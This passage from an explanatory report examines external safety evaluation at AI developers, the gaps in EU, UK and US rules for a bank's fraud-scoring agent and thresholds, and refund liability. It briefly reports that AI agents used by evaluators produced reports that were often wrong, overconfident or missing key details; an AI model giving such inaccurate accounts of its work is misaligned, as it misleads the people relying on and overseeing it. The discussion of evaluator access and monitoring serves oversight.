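METR and Goodfire will work at OpenAI too. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

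OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states that its access is not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

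The criticism is fair, because evaluators who see only what they ask for may not know what to ask for. Conversations with staff could help, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

For an earlier review of Anthropic, METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's AI development had accelerated, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders would have had difficulty discovering this. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates, and an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

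Evaluators also need time. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The bank would learn little about its own agent from even a thorough evaluation of a model, because the agent has different instructions, tools and permissions. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic accepts that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. It can't take the same responsibility for a bank manager's decision to tell the agent to escalate less.

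### Where the duties leave gaps

The duties and voluntary arrangements cover different parts of a mixed decision system.

| Source | Rules | Agent | People | Hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | No, if people wrote them in full | Yes, if high-risk | Training, authority and the power to override | Partly: providers analyse interaction with other AI systems where relevant |
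| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Yes, on the same condition | Whether their involvement is meaningful | Partly: a score can count as the decision |
| US bank guidance (not enforceable) | Generally no | No | Roles and effective challenge | Partly: combined risk from connected models |
| FDA change plans | Only inside a medical device | Planned changes to a medical device | No | No |
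| Embedded evaluators (voluntary) | No | The developer's models, not the bank's agent | No | No |

Banks in the EU also have to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It requires them to control software changes and report major IT incidents, and it covers fixed rules as well as AI. It would help with a mistyped threshold or a server failure, but would do little about a rule that runs exactly as written while fraudsters keep their payments under £200.

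Most of these duties don't cover the fraudulent payment that scored 0.72 against a threshold of 0.75. In the EU, the AI Act's exception for fraud detection probably excludes the agent. Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from significant automated decisions about them, so it applies poorly to a bank that carries out a payment the customer ordered herself. In the US, the guidance on models excludes the agent and, in most cases, the rule. None of the duties in the table requires one person to be responsible for both the score and the threshold.

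Liability fills part of this gap. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending a payment within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. A bank that pays for the frauds it misses has a strong reason to count them, even if no regulator prescribes how. It has much less reason to count the genuine payments it blocks, because most of the harm falls on customers. A bank that sets its blocking threshold based on refunds alone will block too many genuine payments, so it should set a separate limit on wrongful blocks and have someone outside the fraud team enforce it.
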